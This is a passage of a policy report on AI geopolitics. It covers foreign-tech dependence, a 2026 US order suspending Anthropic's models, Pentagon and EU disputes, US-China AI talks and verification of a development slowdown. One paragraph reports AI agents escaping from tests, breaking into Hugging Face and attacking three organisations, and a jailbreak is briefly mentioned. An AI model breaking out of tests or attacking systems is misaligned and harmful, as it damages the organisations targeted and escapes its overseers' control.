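| Supplier's role after the sale | Runs the service every day | Provides spare parts and software updates | None |
| What happens if the supplier stops | The service can end at once | The network becomes less reliable and less secure over time | Existing copies keep working |
| Risk to data | The US government can order the company to hand data over | The supplier might misuse access for maintenance, or hidden access | Little from the developer, if the country runs the model on its own secure machines |
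| Difficulty of replacement | Moving data and rewriting software | Replacing physical equipment | Testing and adapting another model |

This means an American cloud can be used to apply pressure more quickly than a Chinese network. The difference comes from the kind of product, not the country that supplies it. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also rent out cloud computing, and Chinese law, like American law, can require companies to hand over data they store abroad.

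A second supplier adds security only if it can take over the first one's job. Otherwise, using both Chinese and American products can increase the risk. For example, if a hospital needs both a Chinese network and an American cloud to open its records, a dispute with either supplier could take the records offline.

Open-weight models free a country from some dependence. Once a ministry has downloaded a copy, the developer can't withdraw it, raise its price or read the questions officials ask it. Local engineers can also train it further on their own language. Meinhardt and colleagues consider such models a meaningful way to reduce dependence, but only at the model layer, because running them for large numbers of people still requires chips and usually a cloud service.

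Anyone may study, change and share free software, but Kwet noticed that these rights became much less useful once the software ran on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers instead of the user's own. Similarly, a Kenyan ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on a rented American cloud doesn't depend on the model's developer, but it still depends on the cloud company.

The hardware a country needs to run a downloaded model depends on the model's size. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of the one Z.AI built on for GLM-5.4, takes up 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the country needs at least ten chips to hold one copy, and more memory for its users' conversations. Most governments could afford that for a few hundred officials. Serving millions of citizens would take far more chips, and the country might need American permission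 to buy them. A model with 8 billion parameters is much less capable but can run on a laptop.

A downloaded model also keeps the behaviour it learned in training. The DeepSeek model that Quelle and colleagues tested was far less likely to criticise China than to write about harmless political facts. Engineers may be able to remove some of this behaviour with further training, if they notice it. They can't keep the model from falling behind newer ones, and a Chinese developer that publishes a model's parameters today could keep the next version private.

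Still, a South African ministry that ran such a model on American chips in its own building would be hard to cut off quickly. Washington could block the sale of more chips, and the Chinese developer could stop publishing new versions, but the ministry could keep using what it had until the hardware wore out.

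## How control of foreign infrastructure becomes political pressure

A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own chips is hard to cut off, but most governments rent at least some of the digital services they need. When the supplier is foreign, its home government may gain power over those services. That government can impose sanctions or export controls, or it can press the supplier informally, because a company with large government contracts has reasons to keep its biggest customer happy. If the home government uses this power or threatens to, the dependent state can give way, retaliate or build a replacement.

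Strictly speaking, cutting off a service is political pressure only if it comes with a demand. Governments also interrupt services for domestic reasons, and foreign customers then have no demand to meet and can only complain or look for another supplier.

### A prosecutor's email and Ukraine's satellite links

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, over the court's actions against the United States and Israel. Quell (2025), in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, reported for the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to ICC staff, and that Khan had moved to a Swiss provider.

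Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Smith was talking about the whole court and the ICC staff about Khan's account, so their statements conflict less than they appear to. Nobody seems to dispute that Khan lost the account, but there is disagreement about who made that decision. Microsoft maintains that the court made the decisions about user access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

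If Microsoft is right, the case is more worrying in one respect, because the sanctions would have made the court and its supplier nervous enough to switch services off without an order from Washington. Other European institutions took notice. The law firm Steptoe reports that Amsterdam is looking for alternatives to American software after the sanctions, and that the German state of Schleswig-Holstein has told its public bodies to phase in alternatives for email, cloud services and operating systems.

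Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, has carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications since 2022. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting it off while pressing Ukraine for a deal over its minerals. Musk called the report false, and the service continued. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April. By then the United States had also temporarily paused military aid and intelligence sharing, so even if the negotiators did threaten to cut off Starlink, nobody can tell how much the threat affected the deal.

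Musk has also used this power without any government telling him to. In 2023 he said he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in an act of war. Reuters later reported that in 2022 he had ordered staff to switch off coverage during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. A country that depends on a foreign company therefore has to consider the owner's views as well as those of the owner's government.

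### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The widest cut-off so far involved AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

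According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations: Anthropic may have angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company, or officials may have been continuing a separate dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

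None of these explanations involves a demand on Europe. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, describes the order as a hasty reaction by an administration that had only export controls available. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting down America's most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, but the motive matters little to a European hospital or bank that loses a service, and the order showed that an American official could cut one off on a Friday evening.

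The order also hurt some users more than others. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers of a preview version of Mythos, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it. In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos before anyone else. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

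In return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw foreign access again. OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

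Europe suffered little immediate harm. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly as capable and still available, that most businesses did not need the best model, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their work. Cyber defence was the exception. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders most if they get it before attackers do, so even a few weeks' delay can matter.

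### Europe's reaction

European politicians responded angrily. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The European Commission was milder. Its spokesperson said that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, and that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Earlier that month, the Commission had proposed favouring European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI.

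Yet on 25 June, with Fable still offline, the Commission signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply chain for AI. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, France had called the pact colonisation. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. The Commission's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, also asked Washington to guarantee European access to advanced chips and models, but did not get a guarantee.

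Europe therefore complained and promised to build more of its own, but it also moved closer to the government that had just cut it off. A new data centre takes years to build and a European frontier model may take longer, so in the meantime the EU needs to stay on good terms with its supplier. Washington knows this, which probably explains why it saw no need to offer a guarantee.

Access to models was also a form of leverage at the NATO summit in Ankara that July. European governments wanted to use Mythos to strengthen their cyber defences, but only a few countries, including Britain, could initially evaluate it, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). Anthropic's plan to extend access to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries eased the problem but left the final decision with the US government.

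### The Pentagon's fear of its own supplier

Even the US government has worried about depending on a company it does not fully control. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued over both designations.

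In August a federal court in California blocked one of the two designations as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

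The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that the judges at the May hearing asked whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's systems justified the label. Even a model's developer can't fully trace why it gives a particular answer, and a buyer would find it even harder to tell whether an update had made the model refuse certain tasks or do them slightly worse. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply stop buying the model and that officials usually reserve such labels for companies from adversary countries.

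That reply works quite well for the United States, which has several other frontier developers on its own territory, but much less well for a country like Belgium. A Belgian ministry that distrusts a rented American model can't turn to a Belgian equivalent, and it has far less chance of forcing the developer to open its records. It also has to worry that the US government could tell the developer to change or withdraw the model.

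The California ruling gives some reason to doubt that the Pentagon was mainly afraid of Claude, since officials may have wanted to punish a company that disagreed with them. But the majority's reasoning does not depend on the Pentagon's sincerity. If a developer's continuing influence over a model is a security risk for its own government, it is at least as great a risk for a foreign one. European officials could quote the majority opinion to justify excluding American models from sensitive work.

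### European enforcement and American retaliation

Dependent states can put pressure on suppliers too. Under its AI Act, the EU can fine AI developers up to 3% of their yearly sales, and few companies would willingly give up the European market.

In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests during the summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Claude had attacked three organisations. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, although officially it is still assessing the companies' answers. It may lack the authority to investigate, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

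The American response to other European digital rules suggests how Washington might react. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. Trump then announced an investigation under Section 301, a trade law that allows retaliatory tariffs (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the US trade office had earlier named European companies that might face retaliation, including SAP and the French AI developer Mistral. The United States also imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans over the EU's digital rules, according to CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*.

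ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, defends the retaliation. It argues that the EU deliberately set the thresholds in the Digital Markets Act so that they would mostly apply to American firms. They do, but most of the largest platforms are American, and the law also covers China's ByteDance and the Dutch company Booking. The AI inquiry is harder to call discriminatory, because both companies disclosed the incidents themselves.

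In 2025 Trump also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes and rules that he considered unfair, according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*. This was political pressure in the strict sense because it combined a specific demand with a chokepoint to enforce it. The EU has still enforced its rules, as the Google fine shows. The threat may have made the Commission more cautious, but outsiders can't see which cases officials decided not to open.

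### Competing to supply other countries

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports of the American AI "stack", which are packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. The programme aims to get other countries to build on American technology before they build on China's. China's most attractive offer is its open-weight models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Reiners considers them comparable to American models and much cheaper to run, while Froman considers them slightly behind and riskier.

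The American aim of selling widely conflicts with the aim of keeping the power to cut buyers off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rented American model is worth 100 a year to a ministry and a downloaded Chinese one is worth 90. If the American company cuts off the ministry, the ministry loses 200. It should choose the Chinese model if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 5% a year, because at 5% the expected loss is 10 (200 × 0.05), which equals the difference in value between the two models. Before June 2026, many officials might have put the chance at close to zero.

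The example also shows why many buyers will want both models. If keeping the Chinese model ready as a backup costs 2 a year and limits the loss from a cut-off to 20, having both is the best choice whenever the chance of a cut-off is between about 1% and 40%. American companies would then keep most of their foreign business, but Washington would lose much of its leverage.

Some American officials accept this reasoning when the buyer is Chinese. According to Reiners, the administration justified relaxing controls on Nvidia chip sales to China partly by arguing that a shortage would let Huawei take the market. The administration has been less willing to apply this reasoning to allies. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who promotes Pax Silica, has dismissed European plans for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive.

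American technology can also come with conditions. CSIS reports that Washington has tried to put clauses against digital regulation into trade agreements with Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia, among others. In November it proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to the proposal's vague definitions and feared it would limit their freedom to regulate. Countries that turn to China instead may face other kinds of pressure. Beijing has already used rare-earth exports to put pressure on Japan, and it could use a country's dependence on Chinese chips or cloud services in the same way.

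### Remedies and their costs

In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so keep control over them. He divides a country's needs into eight layers: data, software and models, computing power, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and frameworks for AI safety. Because most countries cannot make everything at home, he recommends building agency, interoperability and openness so that a country can influence the systems it uses without controlling all of them.

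Interoperability is the easiest to connect with the cases above, because losing one model is only an inconvenience for a ministry whose software works with several, but staff who have built everything around a single company's tools may need months to switch. Belli's definition also includes skills that a government can't buy quickly. A government with its own data centre but no engineers who understand its models would still depend on foreigners to tell it what had gone wrong.

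| Remedy | What it protects against | What remains exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centres | A foreign cloud company withdrawing its service | Supplies of foreign chips | Very large investment |
| Several suppliers | Trouble with one company, or with one country if the suppliers come from different ones | Anything that all the suppliers have in common | Paying for backups that are seldom used |
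| Open-weight models | Losing access to a rented model | Chips, and access to newer models | Usually weaker performance |
| Capacity shared with other countries | Being too small to invest or bargain alone | Disagreements among the partners | Slow decisions |

Building frontier AI at home is the most expensive option. AI Frontiers puts Meta's planned investment for 2026 at $125 billion, more than Germany's entire defence budget, and Meta's models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It recommends that Europe try anyway, because it expects Europe to need home-grown AI in the long term. It also suggests quickly building data centres that American developers need, so that cutting Europe off would hurt them too. Computing power is scarce enough for this to give Europe some leverage. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity.

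*"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) attacks this kind of bargain on the grounds that Europe would give American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks, and end up more dependent on them. A separate problem is that leverage over an American company helps Europe only as far as that company can influence its own government. Anthropic opposed the June order and had a great deal of money at stake, but still had to obey it.

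Sharing capacity looks more promising for medium-sized countries. AI Frontiers compares it to the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft that several European governments bought and built together. European countries could also work with Japan, South Korea and Canada, which supply important parts of the AI industry. But such projects tend to be slow, because each government wants jobs and contracts for its own companies. The EU has already delayed its planned law on cloud and AI development several times.

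Belli cites scholars who call full AI sovereignty an illusion and prefer resilience, the ability to withstand shocks. In *The sane insanity of digital sovereignty*, Kilcoyne objects more broadly to duplication. Supporters of a European technology stack want the Commission to spend €300 billion on it, while the United States, China and India have their own protective policies. Kilcoyne accepts that each policy is a reasonable response to a real vulnerability, but warns that together they could break up an integrated digital economy that benefits everyone. He works for ITIF, whose funders include American technology companies, but the worry about waste is reasonable regardless of that funding.

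This criticism applies much more to attempts to copy every layer than to a modest backup. A ministry could keep an open-weight model and enough chips for its most important work, much as a hospital keeps an emergency generator. Backups also don't have to take over at once. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* refers to suggestions that American cloud services would keep running for at least six months after a cut-off, which would leave time for diplomacy. If American companies made that promise legally binding, it might reassure Europeans more cheaply than new data centres would. However, the promise would offer little protection if Washington ordered a company to stop sooner, as it did with Fable.

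### Trade disputes rather than armed conflict

None of these disputes has moved two states noticeably closer to fighting each other. The United States and Europe have exchanged complaints, fines, visa bans and tariff threats, and Europeans have started buying some of their software elsewhere, but the two remain military allies. When a European country builds its own data centre, American companies may lose sales, but the United States has little reason to feel less safe. The cycle of mutual fear that drives an arms race is therefore mostly missing.

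The danger is greater where dependence overlaps with military rivalry, as it does between the United States and China over Taiwan's chip factories. Disputes among allies could also contribute indirectly to a war. If a hostile government believed that quarrels over technology had made the United States less likely to defend Europe, it might take risks it would otherwise avoid. There is no public evidence that any government has reasoned this way about AI, and disputes over trade and Ukraine have probably raised far more doubt about the alliance.

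Starlink is the only one of these services whose loss could have changed the course of a war. Cutting it off across Ukraine might have encouraged Russia to press its attack. But Musk said he refused to extend coverage to Crimea because he feared being part of a major escalation. So a supplier's control can restrain a war as well as worsen it. Ukraine, which was fighting for its survival, had good reason to object to a foreign businessman making that decision.

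## What governments have agreed to limit the risk

No government has agreed to limit how fast it develops AI. The agreements so far mostly give officials a way to talk, or state that people should stay in charge of weapons. They could still help prevent a war by interrupting a step towards it, for example by letting a government explain an accident before its rival retaliates. We can judge each agreement by which step it could interrupt, whether it binds anybody and whether anybody has used it.

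### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, both governments published lists of what they had agreed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight items. The text on AI is nearly identical in the White House's list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

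| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for something far more advanced, so an official who did not want to report a break-in by an ordinary AI agent could claim that the term did not cover it. A bigger problem is that, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"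 dialogue amid AI tensions*, nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The channel is meant for cases where a government might mistake an AI accident for an attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, US officials could tell Beijing what had happened while Chinese engineers were still investigating, but neither text obliges them to. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two governments still need to settle which events to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side stays silent. Someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side told the account that they had left specific problems for November because time was short in September.

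Officials held the first session of the dialogue during trade talks earlier that month, before the leaders met, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Linking the dialogue to trade talks gives AI a regular place in the two governments' schedule, but also exposes it to their tariff disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

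It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days after the summit, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next session as due in November. By early December, neither government had publicly reported holding such a session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. There is also no public sign that anyone has used the channel or that it is ready for use.

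### What the Shenzhen summit added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. They held hands and hugged (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but did not settle their dispute over AI chips. The new American rule on remote access took effect the same day.

The main result for AI is known only from the American side. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in two ways, saying both that people would take part in "any military decisions" by AI and that no major military operation would begin without a person's involvement. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

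The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and always keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account, but a rule that only one party has described would be hard to invoke in a crisis.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. The three governments promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired in February. The leaders were therefore adding promises about AI when they had fewer binding limits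 on the weapons that would make an AI-related crisis most dangerous.

### What makes a hotline useful

Governments have had crisis hotlines for more than sixty years. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Washington and Moscow set up a direct teletype link the following year. Its first major test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

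An AI incident channel would ideally work the same way. The Soviet Union could see the aircraft but not their purpose, and Johnson explained it before anyone had to act on a guess. His explanation was also easy to believe, because Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went.

China and the United States have a much worse record. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, Chinese officials did not answer the US ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the telephone link was working. Some Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis channels mainly make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which gives them a reason not to answer.

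Regular contact can help with this. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for it. Officials who exchange reports about small incidents every month would learn what a normal report looks like and whom to ask for more detail. The two armed forces may also get a better channel of their own. According to the Chinese list from September, they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

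Johnson could also ask his own navy where the aircraft were going, whereas an official explaining an AI accident would first need the agent's records, which would probably belong to a company such as OpenAI or Moonshot AI.

### Human control over weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It also required little of either country, because neither had announced any plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

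The statement is still useful because it gives officers in either country an argument against a future proposal to automate a launch, and because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about military AI. Its main weakness is that it covers the decision to launch but not the advice a leader receives beforehand. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning is still formally in control when an AI system recommends a launch. The simulated crises described earlier suggest that this recommendation could depend on how someone phrased the question or which language they used.

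Rules for conventional weapons are at an earlier stage. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), they had discussed these weapons for 13 years, and experts now have two years to write a text. The governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding. The United States wanted a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

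A good text could reduce the danger that two sides' machines start shooting at each other before any commander has decided to fight. But the forum works by consensus, so the countries with the most advanced weapons can block any rule that would seriously restrict them. Supporters of a treaty without the major military powers argue that it would at least set a standard for others to apply. It might, but a treaty without the United States, China or Russia would do little about the conflicts that make up most of this risk.

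### The UN dialogue and the countries outside the race

Most governments are not part of the talks between the US and China. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that include them, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI and neither can impose rules, so they don't directly block any step towards war. They are more relevant to dependence on foreign technology.

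Poorer countries have mainly asked for practical help: access to computing power, training for their own engineers, data in their own languages and money to pay for these. They also wanted a fair share of the seats on the panel, because they expect to live under rules that others write. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a voluntary fund of about $3 billion to provide this help. Split among more than a hundred countries, that would buy each a small data centre or a good training programme, but they would still depend on the same chip suppliers.

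The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, disagree about the UN's role in governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesperson who wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside the talks with Washington. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation at the November summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

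Each position suits the government that holds it. China can win support at the UN by backing poorer countries' requests, and it has more to gain from rules that restrain the country now in the lead. The United States would have to share influence over a technology in which its own companies are ahead. But a government can have a selfish reason for a good proposal, and the countries asking for computing power need it whatever China's motives are.

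### Responses to influence operations

No agreement between the major powers bans influence operations. Governments and companies respond to them separately. The most common response is for a platform or an AI company to remove the operators' accounts, which limits how many people an operation reaches. But operators can open new accounts or run an open-weight model on their own machines.

Governments can also publicly name the state they hold responsible for a campaign. If they do this carefully, officials and voters are less likely to blame the wrong country, especially if outsiders can check the evidence. But naming a state can also start a dispute that a campaign with only a hundred viewers would not have caused by itself. To limit both risks, a government might publish the fake accounts at once, so that people can recognise them, and raise the question of responsibility privately.

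Some governments have gone further and imposed sanctions over influence campaigns. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it accused of using generative AI to spread false stories about the American election. The Treasury said the centre had built its own server for its AI tools so that foreign hosting companies could not shut them down. A year later the European Union sanctioned John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer based in Moscow whom it linked to the Storm-1516 operation. Sanctions freeze money and block travel, so they probably do more to discourage a marketing firm with foreign clients than an intelligence officer with no plans to leave Russia.

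The United States has withdrawn from much of this work since 2025. That February, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had investigated influence campaigns and warned the companies whose services the campaigns used. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April, and the director of national intelligence announced cuts to another centre in August. In January 2026 the administration said it would also leave a European centre in Helsinki that studies such threats.

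Officials defended these closures by arguing that the offices had encouraged platforms to censor Americans. Government pressure on platforms to remove lawful opinions is a danger, but the administration could have banned it without disbanding the teams that traced foreign operators. Without these offices, the American public depends more on reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have commercial interests. The closures may slightly reduce tension in one way, because a government that finds fewer campaigns has fewer to protest about. But when a serious campaign appears during a crisis, Washington will have fewer experienced people to identify who is behind it.

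### Why a slowdown would need verification

An agreement to develop AI more slowly would do far more than any of these measures, because it would address the race itself. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that teams cannot make agreements, but we can extend it to show what an agreement would require. In the earlier example, the leader had a lead of 0.2 and enmity was 0.5. The leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.4, so there was a 60% chance of disaster. The second team's expected payoff was 0.2.

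If the two teams agree to take every precaution, the leader still wins, the chance of disaster falls to zero and the second team's share rises to 0.5, so both are better off. But the second team could gain more by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would let it overtake the leader and collect almost 0.8. The leader can predict this, so it has little reason to sign.

Now add inspectors who may catch the cheating early enough for the leader to return to a safety level of 0.4, which leaves the second team with 0.2 again:

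expected value of cheating = 0.8 − 0.6 × chance of being caught

Keeping the agreement is worth 0.5, so cheating is the worse choice once the chance of being caught is above one half. Inspectors can therefore miss some cheating, but they have to work quickly.

Verification can't do this if the rivals are hostile enough. When enmity is 1, the second team gains nothing from the leader's success, so it has nothing to lose by being caught and will cheat unless detection is certain. An agreement would then have to offer it something else, such as chips or a share of the benefits. In practice, China would need a reason to prefer a safe American success to no success at all.

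What inspectors could check today depends on what the agreement limits.

| Subject of the limit | What outsiders can verify in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large data centres | Location and approximate size, from satellite images and electricity use |
| Number of AI chips | A rough estimate from sales and customs records, with gaps for smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Size of a training run | Very little without the developer's cooperation |
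| Capability and safety of an unreleased model | Only what tests can show, if the developer gives access |
| New training methods | Almost nothing |

Training runs matter most for a slowdown, and researchers have proposed ways to inspect them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests that chips could regularly save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the run to check whether it produced the snapshot. Other inspectors would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large secret supply. No government has adopted such a system. It would also need to protect trade secrets, because a developer would be worse off than with no agreement if inspectors could copy its model.

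The Chip Security Act before Congress would begin tracking chips, but only American chips sent abroad. China is unlikely to see this as verification, since it would let the United States monitor chips held by other countries but give them no way to monitor the chips it holds itself.

Limits on computing power would also become less effective as developers learned to do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

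### Whether the race can be slowed

The Trump administration's position is roughly that the race can be made safer but not slower. Bessent says the agreement on military decisions has "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories must keep their lead. This approach requires little trust, since both countries gain if an accident doesn't turn into a war, whoever is ahead. Sharing test methods also helps, because it makes precautions easier to take. But some precautions take time, such as delaying a release until researchers understand why a model misbehaved, and neither country will take many of those for long if it thinks its rival won't.

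Those who think a slowdown is possible, including Amodei, want the two countries to agree on as much as they can verify. Abiri proposes that they next negotiate what developers must do before releasing a system. Such minimum requirements would slow both countries a little without an agreement on how fast AI may advance. The Cold War gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, when they were at least as hostile as the United States and China are now. They could check those limits largely by satellite because missile silos are easy to count.

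They also had arsenals of comparable size, which made equal limits acceptable. China today resists limits on its nuclear weapons partly because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Limits on computing power would raise the same problem. Freezing both countries at their current level would preserve the American lead, so China would object, while an equal ceiling would require the United States to give up far more than China. Requiring safety tests avoids this problem better than either limit because it doesn't depend on how many chips a country has.

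Sceptics reply that any agreement would mainly bind the more open side. American companies face journalists, courts and employees who may report violations, whereas a Chinese laboratory working for the state could hide far more. The Soviet Union hid violations of an earlier agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. It signed in 1972, then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, and the United States had already given up its own biological weapons.

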